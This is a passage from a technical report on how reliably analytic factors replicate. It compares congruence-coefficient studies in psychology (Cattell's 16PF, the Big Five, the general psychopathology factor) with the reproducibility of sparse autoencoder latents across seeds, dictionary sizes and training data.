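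The subtraction is necessary because a larger dictionary has more latents that could match a concept by chance. If each untrained latent had a 1 per cent chance of matching a concept well, the chance of at least one match would be 63 per cent with 100 independent latents and almost 100 per cent with 1,000. Klotz and colleagues also test the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in a single attribute. A latent for striped bellies, for example, should become active when the belly changes from plain to striped. Of the measures they compared, only this test and their matching score reliably distinguished trained from untrained SAEs.

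The appropriate baseline depends on the claim. The table lists the main choices; its last column is an interpretation original to this report.

| Baseline | What remains | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random data of the same size | Numbers of cases and variables | The data have some structure |
| Shuffled concept labels | The activations | The activations are related to the concept |
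| Random hypotheses | The real data and the method | This hypothesis fits better than an arbitrary one |
| Untrained network | The architecture and the text | Training the network added something |
| SAE with random directions | The trained network | Learning the directions added something |

A baseline that removes too much makes the test too easy. Beating random data does not show that a network learned anything, just as beating guessing did not show that BERT's layers had computed sentiment. A baseline can also keep too much. A network with random layers but trained embeddings retains part of what the model learned, so a score that fails to beat it may still reflect learning. Some baselines are uninformative for particular methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations as a possible baseline. They are useful for testing claims about single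 neurons but not for testing an SAE, whose score should barely change because it can rotate its dictionary in the same way and reconstruct the activations equally well.

Scores for random and trained networks can also be on different scales. Shi and colleagues mention that SAEs from a random network scored higher than SAEs from a trained one on a measure of how selectively latents affect probes. But the measure is relative to the accuracy of each network's own probes, which was much lower in the random network, so the two scores were not directly comparable.

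*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from these requirements because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. But the exemption cannot cover using a high label score as evidence that a latent represents something the network learned. That claim needs at least a comparison with an untrained network, analysed with the same SAE settings, labelling model and method of selecting latents.

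## Replication of factors in psychology

A factor that beats a random baseline may still depend on the particular people, tests or analyst that produced it. Psychologists therefore look for the same factors in new samples, with other questionnaires and in other languages. To judge whether two studies found the same factor, they need a measure of how closely the factors match.

### The congruence coefficient

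The usual measure is the congruence coefficient, which compares two columns of loadings on the same tests. If test i has the loading aᵢ in one study and bᵢ in the other, the coefficient is

c = Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σᵢ aᵢ² × Σᵢ bᵢ²)

Suppose the verbal factor in the four-test battery has loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0 and 0, and a new sample gives 0.7, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2. The products of the paired loadings add up to 0.98, and the squared loadings add up to 1.13 for the first set and 0.90 for the second, so c = 0.98/√(1.13 × 0.90) = 0.97.

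Researchers asked practising factor analysts to judge how similar pairs of factors were. The answers suggested that a Tucker's congruence coefficient from 0.85 to 0.94 means fair similarity and that a value above 0.95 means the factors are equal. A coefficient of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees between the factors' loading vectors, and 0.85 to 32 degrees. In *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020) describe the cut-offs in use, from 0.80 to 0.95, as mostly rules of thumb. They add that significance tests help little, because a value below 0.80 can be significant even when the factors are known to differ.

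Unlike a correlation, the congruence coefficient is calculated without subtracting each factor's average loading. If every test loads positively on two factors, the congruence between the factors can be high even when different tests load most strongly on each.

The coefficient also depends on the axes. After the 45-degree rotation of the four-test battery, the verbal factor has a congruence of only 0.73 with the new general factor, although both solutions describe the same plane. Researchers often apply Procrustes rotation first to remove such differences, but this also raises the congruence of unrelated factors. *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* (Korth and Tucker, 1975) uses simulations to estimate the values to expect when researchers match unrelated factors. Hans and Sybil Eysenck used a related coefficient to compare personality factors across countries.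 Their critics took an artificial table of loadings for 40 variables on eight factors, shuffled the loadings within each column, and still obtained matches as high as 0.98.

### Cattell's sixteen personality factors

Raymond Cattell began his search for the factors of personality by questioning how well earlier findings had replicated. *The Description of Personality* (1943) reviewed some two dozen factor analyses that had produced about fifty factors. Another psychologist, Wolfle, found the agreement among these encouraging, but Cattell was more impressed by how many had failed to reappear. He also suspected that some of the agreement came from shared interests, since investigators who choose similar traits will find similar factors. All but two of the investigators who had found a factor of will and character were English, while every study that had found a dominance factor was American.

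His remedy was to sample all aspects of personality, which he called the trait sphere. He assumed that language had already recorded every aspect that mattered. He reduced a published list of several thousand English trait words to 171 traits, grouped these into a few dozen clusters, and factor-analysed ratings of people on the clusters. Twelve factors from ratings and four more from questionnaires became the basis of his Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire (16PF). Because of rotational indeterminacy, he put great weight on finding the same factors in different samples and with different sets of variables.

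Other researchers often could not find Cattell's factors. Edgar Howarth and J. A. Browne analysed the individual items of the 16PF in 1971 and did not recover the sixteen factors. *Factor Theory of Personality with Particular Emphasis on Cattell's 16PF* (Eaves, 1989), a review for the Australian Army, describes several other objections. The psychologist Donald Peterson argued that little variance remained after the first two or three factors, and that the sixteen changed too much between analyses. Two broader factors, introversion-extraversion and adjustment, were far more constant. Eysenck, White and Soueif separately analysed items from the questionnaires of Guilford, Cattell and Eysenck. The broad factors were virtually identical in all three sets, but the narrower, primary factors showed little agreement. The Eysencks also compared primary factors in men and women, and found hardly any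 with a clear counterpart in the other sex.

Cattell replied that his critics extracted too few factors and rotated them badly. In *An Investigation of the Common Factor Space of Some Well-Known Questionnaire Scales*, Barton and Cattell gave the 16PF, Eysenck's inventory and several other scales to 167 students. A plot of the eigenvalues suggested 23 factors for the 51 variables. They used Procrustes rotation to turn the first sixteen towards the factors of the 16PF, then adjusted the axes by hand 18 times, until 80 per cent of the loadings were close to zero. All sixteen factors appeared, and Eysenck's extraversion scale loaded on two of them, which fitted Cattell's view that Eysenck had measured a broad combination of primary factors.

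This is weak evidence for the sixteen factors. Barton and Cattell measured each factor with two forms of the same scale, which will correlate whether or not the scale measures a basic trait. The rotation target also favoured the expected answer. With 23 factors and 51 variables, the k/p formula for random data gives a congruence of about 0.67 with any target column. Barton and Cattell argued that a far-fetched target would have produced very large correlations among the factors, whereas theirs were small to moderate. The largest was 0.64 in absolute value.

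The dispute over rotation had substance, because the choice of method affected the results. Burdsal and Bolton (1979), in *An item factoring of 16PF-E*, applied seven rotation methods to the answers of 449 rehabilitation clients. Depending on the method, between 14.3 and 80.8 per cent of the loadings were near zero. Graphical rotation recovered 14 of the 16 factors at a statistically significant level. Someone who tried only one of the less effective methods could have reported a failure to replicate from the same answers. But Pilling's objection to choosing a rotation method after seeing the results applies here too.

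Cattell and Krug (1986), in *The Number of Factors in the 16PF*, reviewed more than 50 studies and blamed much of the disagreement on misunderstandings of factor-analytic method. Cattell later conceded that most recent analyses had used the questionnaire's scales as variables, and so might have perpetuated an old structure. In *A cross-validation of primary personality structure in the 16 P.F.* (1994), he divided the 184 items into 46 groups of four without regard to their scales, which made this a better test than Barton and Cattell's. Analyses of 250 students and 780 adults gave 22 and 21 factors, most of which matched. Cattell mentioned "one or two poor matches" but listed five of the original sixteen factors, among them dominance and self-sufficiency, and suggested that differences between the two populations might be responsible.

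According to Eaves, by 1989 almost all the researchers who supported Cattell were his students and colleagues, while nearly everyone else found little value in his results. Successful replications that come mostly from one group are hard to interpret, because the group may have had the necessary skill in rotation or may have shared the expectations that guided it.

### The Big Five across languages

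Five broader factors had better luck. In 1949, Donald Fiske found five factors in ratings of trainee clinical psychologists, and similar ones appeared whether the trainees rated themselves or others rated them. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal examined eight samples in 1961, and again found five. These became known as the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect. The studies covered different people and raters but drew their variables from Cattell's set, so they could not show that five factors would emerge from an independent choice of traits. (Whether the five factors fit a confirmatory model is a separate question, and they often do so poorly.)

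Repeating the whole process in another language is a more independent test. In the lexical approach, researchers collect personality words from a language's dictionary, ask people to rate themselves or others on these words, and factor-analyse the ratings. De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, compared 14 sets of trait words from 12 languages. They extracted one factor from each set, then two, and so on up to six, which gave 14 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 294 factors.

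De Raad and colleagues compared each of the 91 pairs of sets using the words the two sets shared. They applied varimax and then Procrustes rotation, and calculated congruence coefficients. On average, only solutions with up to three factors replicated. The three factors correspond to extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

Procrustes rotation inflates the agreement in this comparison, while imperfect translation reduces it. The number of shared words can also be small. In an earlier comparison of 13 structures by De Raad's group, only about 30 per cent of the variables in one study had a counterpart in another, and the average congruence of matched factors was about 0.75. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, who favour six factors, disputed the conclusion that only three replicate, and De Raad and colleagues defended it in a reply the same year.

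Some of the five factors replicate better than others. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) summarises an earlier analysis of six European studies, in which conscientiousness replicated, extraversion and agreeableness often split into two factors each, and emotional stability and intellect often failed to appear in coherent form. The splits may be a consequence of these failures. If the data support only three coherent factors, an analyst who insists on five has to fill the other two places, and can do so by splitting the large factors.

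Saucier (2009) reviewed lexical studies in 16 languages and found that structures with one or two factors replicate most easily. He also thought that structures with more factors were likely to predict other variables better, so the number that replicates best may not be the most useful. Factors can also differ in content even when their number replicates. One analysis pooled trait words from several languages and reduced 4,642 variables to 922 common terms. The pooled data clearly supported two factors. Two factors were also easy to find in each language's data, but their relation to the Big Five varied.

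### The general factor of psychopathology

People with one mental disorder are more likely to have others. Since 2012, many researchers have explained this with a general factor of psychopathology, or p, on which all symptoms load. They usually fit a bifactor model, in which each symptom also loads on a factor specific to its domain. The domains are typically internalising disorders such as anxiety and depression, externalising disorders such as alcohol abuse, and thought disorders such as psychosis and mania.

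The general psychopathology factor, p, is easy to replicate when the measures and the population stay the same. In a Swedish study of ten psychiatric diagnoses, *Exploring the genetic etiology across the continuum of the general psychopathology factor*, all ten loaded positively on p, and the congruence between siblings' factors was 0.99 to 1.00.

Levin-Aspenson, Watson and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the General Factor of Psychopathology?*, compared three large American data sets drawn from population surveys and patients. The models generally fitted well and congruence was strong, but the interpretation of the general factor, p, still varied with the sample and the method. They concluded that p had no clear definition that would hold in other samples and guide test construction.

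Heinrich, Geiser and colleagues (2021), in *On the Meaning of the "P Factor" in Symmetrical Bifactor Models*, explain one way in which the content shifts. In a bifactor model, a person's mania score, apart from a constant, is

mania = λ_P × P + λ_T × T + ε

P is the general factor, T is the factor specific to thought disorder, and ε is measurement error. In practice the specific factor often collapses, meaning its variance or loadings come out near zero, and researchers then drop it from the model. Mania, psychosis and obsessive-compulsive disorder then load on P alone, so P becomes whatever those three have in common. In an influential model by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues, scores on the general factor correlated at 0.997 with scores on an ordinary thought-disorder factor. In other studies that Heinrich and colleagues examine, the general factor amounts to a factor for depression and anxiety,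 or for autism. They cite a review of 82 bifactor studies across psychology that found collapsed factors or other anomalies in at least 50.

Heinrich and colleagues demonstrated the effect using 450 people's answers to nine questionnaire items on sadness, low appetite and concentration problems. They fitted three models, each omitting the specific factor for a different symptom, and all three fitted the data well. The table gives the range of loadings on the general factor.

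| Items | Sadness factor omitted | Low-appetite factor omitted | Concentration factor omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 0.90–0.96 | 0.45–0.54 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Low appetite | 0.45–0.52 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.34–0.41 |
| Concentration problems | 0.59–0.70 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.85–0.96 |

The general factor represents sadness in the first model, low appetite in the second and concentration problems in the third. Yet the congruence between the general factors for sadness and concentration problems is 0.96 (calculated for this report), which makes them the same factor by the usual cut-off. In the same data, sadness and concentration problems correlate at only 0.74, so each leaves 45 per cent of the other's variance unexplained. The congruence is high because all nine loadings on both factors are positive. This may also explain why Levin-Aspenson and colleagues found strong congruence across three data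 sets even though the factors' interpretations varied.

Studies of p include different diagnoses, which also makes it hard to settle what p is. Southward, Cheavens and Coccaro (2023), in *Defining the p-factor*, list five theories: a disposition to negative emotion, impulsive responses to emotion, disordered thought, low cognitive functioning and impairment in daily life. Researchers had mostly inferred these from the diagnoses that loaded highest in their studies. Watts and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of the P-Factor Literature* (2023), object that after hundreds of studies, researchers still mistake good fit for validity and produce general factors that replicate poorly.

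Defenders of p can cite *The General Factor of Psychopathology (p)* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2023), which found that p performed similarly however it was modelled in data from a British study of twins. If different versions of p rank people in much the same order, a researcher who only wants to summarise someone's overall burden need not worry much about which version to use. But this finding covers different models of one data set, not how p's content changes when the symptoms and samples differ.

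Heinrich and colleagues propose that researchers decide beforehand which domain should define the general factor, and measure that domain directly. The factor then keeps its meaning when other domains are added to the model or removed. Because the researcher has fixed its content, the factor is easier to compare across studies, but finding it again no longer counts as a discovery that all disorders share a cause.

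### Sample size, indicators and the number of factors

A factor can fail to return because it was never there, or because the study was too weak to find it. A rough calculation, original to this report, shows how the design matters. Suppose a factor has a loading of λ on m of 20 tests and zero on the rest. Suppose also that sampling adds to each estimated loading an independent error with a standard deviation of 1/√N, about the standard error of a small correlation among N people. Between two samples, the errors cancel on average in the numerator of the congruence coefficient but add 20/N to the denominator, so

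c ≈ mλ² / (mλ² + 20/N)

| Tests that load on the factor | Loading | Congruence, N = 100 | Congruence, N = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

Doubling the loadings helps as much as quadrupling the sample size. The formula leaves out errors in placing the axes, which are larger for weak factors, so the lower rows are probably too optimistic.

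Robert MacCallum, Keith Widaman and colleagues reached similar conclusions from artificial data in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (1999) and rejected a single minimum sample size. Fewer than 100 people can be enough when the factors explain more than 60 per cent of each test's variance and several tests measure each factor. With weak tests and many poorly measured factors, a study may need well over 500.

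By this standard, Cattell's critics could easily have missed real factors. For a study with Barton and Cattell's design (167 people, 51 variables and two scales per factor) and loadings of 0.7, the same formula gives an expected congruence of only 0.76 between two samples, even if all 23 factors exist. This weakens the case against the sixteen factors, but such a study cannot provide much evidence for them either.

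The number of indicators matters only if they are distinct. Eysenck distinguished factors that connect dissimilar items from what he called tautological factors, whose items are nearly the same. According to Eaves, Eysenck pointed out that anyone could create any number of tautological factors by rewriting one questionnaire item in slightly different ways. Such a factor has high loadings and will replicate very well, but only because its items are versions of the same question.

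Extracting too many factors lowers agreement between samples because, once the real factors have been extracted, the next column consists mostly of noise, which is unrelated from one sample to another. Rotation can then spread this noise over the other columns or split a real factor to fill the extra column, as may have happened with extraversion and agreeableness. Greene, Watts and colleagues (2023) compared models of psychopathology that all fitted well but differed in how well they replicated, and identified overextraction as one of the problems. However, extracting few factors is not always safer, as simulations by Tucker, Koopman and Linn showed.

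Good model fit is a poor substitute for these checks. *Recommendations for adjudicating among alternative structural models of psychopathology* (Waldman et al., 2023) uses simulations to show the limits of the usual fit indices, and recommends also looking at the size, consistency and precision of the loadings. Van Bork and colleagues (2017) argue that when several models are nearly alike, researchers should not expect the literature to converge on one of them. They add that the true explanation of the correlations may not be a factor model. Disorders could, for example, cause one another, as when insomnia leads to low mood.

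### Predictions for other exploratory methods

The record in psychology suggests five predictions for any method that searches data for factors or features. Extending them beyond psychology is original to this report.

1. Two analyses will agree on the space that their factors span before they agree on the axes within it. Comparing results before and after Procrustes rotation can test this, provided that random factors go through the same rotation. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can span the whole space whatever it has learned, so there the prediction applies to smaller groups of directions.
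2. Strong and common factors will replicate before weak and rare ones. An average over all factors can therefore conceal a reliable core or a large unreliable remainder.
3. Beyond the number that the data can support, extracting more factors will lower the average agreement, even if the strongest ones remain stable.
4. Analysts who share variables, rotation targets or ways of preparing the data can agree on factors that reflect those choices. Agreement is stronger evidence when they made the choices independently.
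5. A recurring label can hide changing content, and so can a high congruence coefficient if all the loadings are positive. To detect the change, a researcher has to compare which variables dominate each factor and how the factors relate to other measures.

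## Replication of features across training runs, dictionary sizes and models

SAE researchers can check whether a latent replicates by retraining the SAE from a new seed, and some have done so dozens of times. Their results seem to conflict. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) reports that two SAEs trained on the same activations shared only 42 per cent of their latents. Peng and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of the latents in a small dictionary had a counterpart in each of five larger dictionaries. The studies used different networks, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match, which explains much of the difference.

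### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so latent 17 in one run need not correspond to latent 17 in the next. Researchers first have to pair latents across runs, usually by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions. This cosine has the same formula as the congruence coefficient in factor analysis, with a latent's weights in each neuron taking the place of a factor's loadings on each test. SAE training normally fixes the length of every decoder direction at one, so the denominator of the coefficient is one and the coefficient is simply the sum of products.

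There are two common ways to form the pairs. The maximum-cosine rule gives each latent its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if several latents end up with the same neighbour. The Hungarian algorithm uses every latent once and finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. Suppose that dictionaries A and B have two latents each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
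| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The maximum-cosine rule pairs both A1 (cosine 0.95) and A2 (0.90) with B1, for an average of 0.93. The Hungarian algorithm matches latents one to one. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because their cosines sum to 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.50, while the alternative pairing gives 0.95 + 0.30 = 1.25. The average is then 0.75. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, the maximum-cosine rule counts both A latents as shared, while the Hungarian algorithm counts only A2. The maximum-cosine result does not show that B has one latent where A has two.

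The choice makes little difference in real dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose matched essentially the same share of latents either way, and in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98 per cent.

### What a cosine of 0.7 means

Most of these studies count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match. Factor analysts would call 0.7 a failed replication, since they usually require at least 0.85 for even fair similarity. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and each accounts for only 49 per cent of the other's squared length.

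A cosine of 0.7 is much harder to reach by chance in a neural network than in a test battery. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. With ten tests, the standard deviation is 0.32, and about one random pair in 120 exceeds 0.7. An analyst who compares a factor with ten unrelated ones therefore has roughly an 8 per cent chance of finding a "match". In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the standard deviation is 0.036, so 0.7 is 19 standard deviations from zero. If a feature were compared with 32,768 random directions, the closest would typically have a cosine of only about 0.15 with it.

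Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because real activations vary far more along some directions than others. A GPT-2 with random weights is a harder baseline. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found a difference in reproducibility between this model and the trained GPT-2, and the difference holds over a wide range of cut-offs.

A cosine of 0.7 is therefore strong evidence that two latents are related, but weak evidence that they represent the same thing. Suppose "tree" and "sidewalk" have perpendicular directions a and b. A latent that merges them has the direction (a + b)/√2, and its cosine with each is 0.71, so it counts as a match for either. The absorbed latent for "short" in the earlier example, (0.707, 0.707), also counts as a match for the correct direction, (0, 1). Two latents can even be perpendicular to each other when each has a cosine of 0.7 with a third.

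### Retraining from new seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of a feedforward block in Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. They paired latents across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same counterpart and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two runs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

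They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. If every latent had the same 42 per cent chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1 per cent would fail to recur in any of the other eight runs (0.58⁸ = 0.013). The actual figure was about 35 per cent. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are, so the average recurrence rate describes few of them well.

Latents shared between runs had more accurate labels on average, but some unshared latents also had accurate labels. One unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The latent it was matched with in the other run responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10. So a single training run can miss features that a person would find meaningful, and an accurate label does not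 mean that a latent will appear in another run.

Agreement fell when Paulo and Belrose used more latents or let more of them be active at once, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. They attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, since training from different starting points can lead to different optima. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features "truly used" by the network.

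Paulo and Belrose also point to a problem with Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Another group had used the collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably succeeded because of the shared seed. Two latents that start in the same random direction are more likely to end up close together, whatever the network contains.

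### Stable latents, unstable latents and the space they share

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimates how often each latent recurs across training runs. It trains 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2, takes one SAE as a reference, and counts how many of the other 95 contain a match for each of its latents. On average, a latent recurred in about 75 per cent of the runs. The paper calls a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95 per cent of runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5 per cent.

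| Kind of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The L1 penalty gave the most stable latents but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU explained as much variance as the largest TopK setting with a third as many unstable latents, so better reconstruction does not always mean less stability. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent.

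Among TopK SAEs, those with fewer active latents replicate better, but this does not show that they recover the true features more accurately. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's data with planted features, the training objective favoured mixtures of features when L0, the number of active latents per input, was too low. If the objective favours the same mixtures in every run, they may replicate well.

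The unstable latents in GPT-2 were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To allow for this, the paper removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had a much smaller effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 per cent accuracy using only the labels.

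Although the unstable latents do not recur individually, as a group they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run. In the paper, a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their decoder directions worked almost as well on dictionaries from other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of around 0.7 (labelling every latent unstable would give about 0.2). The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for those of the original run.

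Some of this overlap would occur by chance. The unstable latents have an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions they use, of about 60 per cent of the 768 available. By the k/p formula used earlier for Procrustes rotation, a random subspace of that size captures about 60 per cent of the squared length of an arbitrary direction. The evidence therefore comes from the smaller sets of main directions, where less overlap is expected by chance, and from the classifier.

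A synthetic example in the paper shows how latents can be unstable when features share a low-dimensional subspace. The example has 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in random directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a latent in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. This is close to rotational indeterminacy, because the plane is determined but the directions within it are not. The paper does not claim that all unstable latents in real networks arise this way.

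It also pools the latents of several runs, removes near-duplicates and initializes a new SAE with those that recur most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. Starting from the least reproducible latents gave much worse reconstructions.

### Average similarity

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about replication across training runs. They pair features from different runs with the Hungarian algorithm and measure consistency as the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80.

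An average cosine of 0.80 is compatible with many failed matches. For example, if 60 per cent of pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and the rest have 0.50, the average is 0.78, but 40 per cent of latents miss the 0.7 cut-off. The average would be the same if every pair had a cosine of 0.78, and then no latents would miss the cut-off. For each kind of SAE, Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest consistency, so their scores show what careful tuning can achieve rather than how consistent a typical SAE is.

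Consistency depended strongly on how often a latent was active:

| Activations per million tokens | Pairs of latents | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Similar directions also tended to receive similar labels. When a language model rated the similarity of two labels from 1 to 10, the average was 8.3 for pairs of directions with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below 0.11.

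Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard SAEs with an L1 penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Part of the reason may be that the standard SAE in Song and colleagues' experiments had many rarely active latents, which lowered its average consistency. They also used Pythia-160M, while the other two studies made the comparison on GPT-2, and all three used different training settings. Neither ranking can be safely generalised until someone tests both kinds of SAE on both models with the same settings.

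Their planted data also show that two SAE runs can disagree even when both have found the true features. With 160 latents for 80 planted features, the latents that best matched those features had an average cosine of 0.95 with them, but two runs had an average cosine of only 0.77 with each other because they used their spare latents differently.

Nelson and colleagues tried to make both the dictionary and the codes more reproducible. On Pythia-160M, allowing latents to take negative values raised the average cosine from 0.81 to 0.87 and the overlap between active latents from 40 to 63 per cent, but made reconstruction slightly worse. A more powerful, multi-step encoder gave the best reconstruction but the least reproducible results, with an average cosine of 0.80 and an overlap of 38 per cent. The same encoder had brought both figures to almost 100 per cent on planted data. They suspect that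 training on real activations fails to reach the best solution, since the encoder is clearly expressive enough.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a larger SAE keeps the latents of a smaller one and adds new ones. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others could replace latents of its own that behaved similarly. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and found that many latents split into combinations of latents from a smaller dictionary. For example, a latent for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that small dictionaries are incomplete and that the latents of large ones are not elementary,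 so researchers should choose a size that suits their task.

Peng and colleagues tested the opposite expectation, which follows from their theorem that common features are recovered first. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, two models that turn a whole text into one vector. For each latent in a smaller dictionary, they looked for a match in every larger one. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they matched latents by their activations across texts instead of by their directions, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent.

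Persistence was lower for both smaller and larger dictionaries. It was 59 and 51 per cent for dictionaries with 512 latents, which had to match eight larger ones, and 49 and 39 per cent for those with 32,768 latents, which had to match only two.

A latent can change its behaviour even when its direction stays nearly the same. Peng and colleagues followed the latent for words beginning with "a" through three Gemini dictionaries. Its directions in the two smaller dictionaries each had a cosine of about 0.9 with its direction in the largest, so all three would count as matches.

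| Latents in the dictionary | Words in "ab" that activate the "a" latent | Words in "ap" that activate it |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% |

The medium-sized dictionary had separate latents for "ab" and "ap", each of which included part of the "a" direction. As in feature absorption, they fired on most of those words in place of the general "a" latent. In the largest dictionary, the general latent reappeared alongside the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let more latents be active in the smaller dictionaries, which suggests that setting L0 too low caused most of it.

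This gives a possible answer to the "Einstein" example. Peng and colleagues think such composite latents disappear as dictionaries grow, if L0 is also large enough. Among their latents for two-letter beginnings, the median cosine between directions fell from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents to 0.01 in one of 131,072, which left little shared direction to split off. But word beginnings are a convenient case, because every word has exactly one. Repeating Leask and colleagues' decomposition on the largest of these dictionaries would show whether latents for people and places also stop splitting.

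### Changing the training data

Researchers who change only the seed or dictionary size are still training on the same texts. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, which is closer to repeating a factor analysis on a new sample of people. Between 26 and 59 per cent of latents matched, depending on which two collections were compared. At most 15 per cent of the collections' principal components matched, and usually only about 1 per cent did.

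The range covers very different tests. One of the five collections contains the other four, and only two of the ten pairs share no texts. One of those two pairs compares sources built on Wikipedia with the rest, which is a real change of population.

Principal components are also a weak baseline. They correspond to the unrotated axes that factor analysts regard as arbitrary, and small changes in the data can mix components of similar variance. Varimax-rotated components would have been a fairer baseline, since Rohe and Zeng showed that varimax can also recover sparse factors. (This objection is original to this report.) The comparison shows that sparse directions replicate better than directions of greatest variance, but not that an SAE is needed to find them.

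### Why the replication rates differ

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of their Gemini SAEs from new seeds, which allows a direct comparison with the other studies. The table lists the results that use the 0.7 cut-off, in order of dictionary size.

| Source | Activations | Latents | Latents per dimension | Matched under a new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 512 | 0.2 | 92% |
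| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | 1.3 | 87% |
| *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 21 | 75% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | 11 | 54% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 43 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 32 | 30% |

Agreement falls steadily as dictionaries grow, even across different networks. Most of the apparent conflict between results comes from comparing a dictionary of 4,096 latents with dictionaries of 32,768 and 131,072. At 32,768 latents, the two embedding models' persistence rates of 49 and 39 per cent are close to Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent.

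The smallest dictionaries, with 4,096 latents, are also closer to factor analysis than to the dictionaries people usually train on language models. They have about a third more latents than Gemini's embeddings have dimensions (3,072), and exactly as many as Nemotron's (4,096). The usual dictionaries have many more latents than dimensions, so there are many more ways to represent the same activation.

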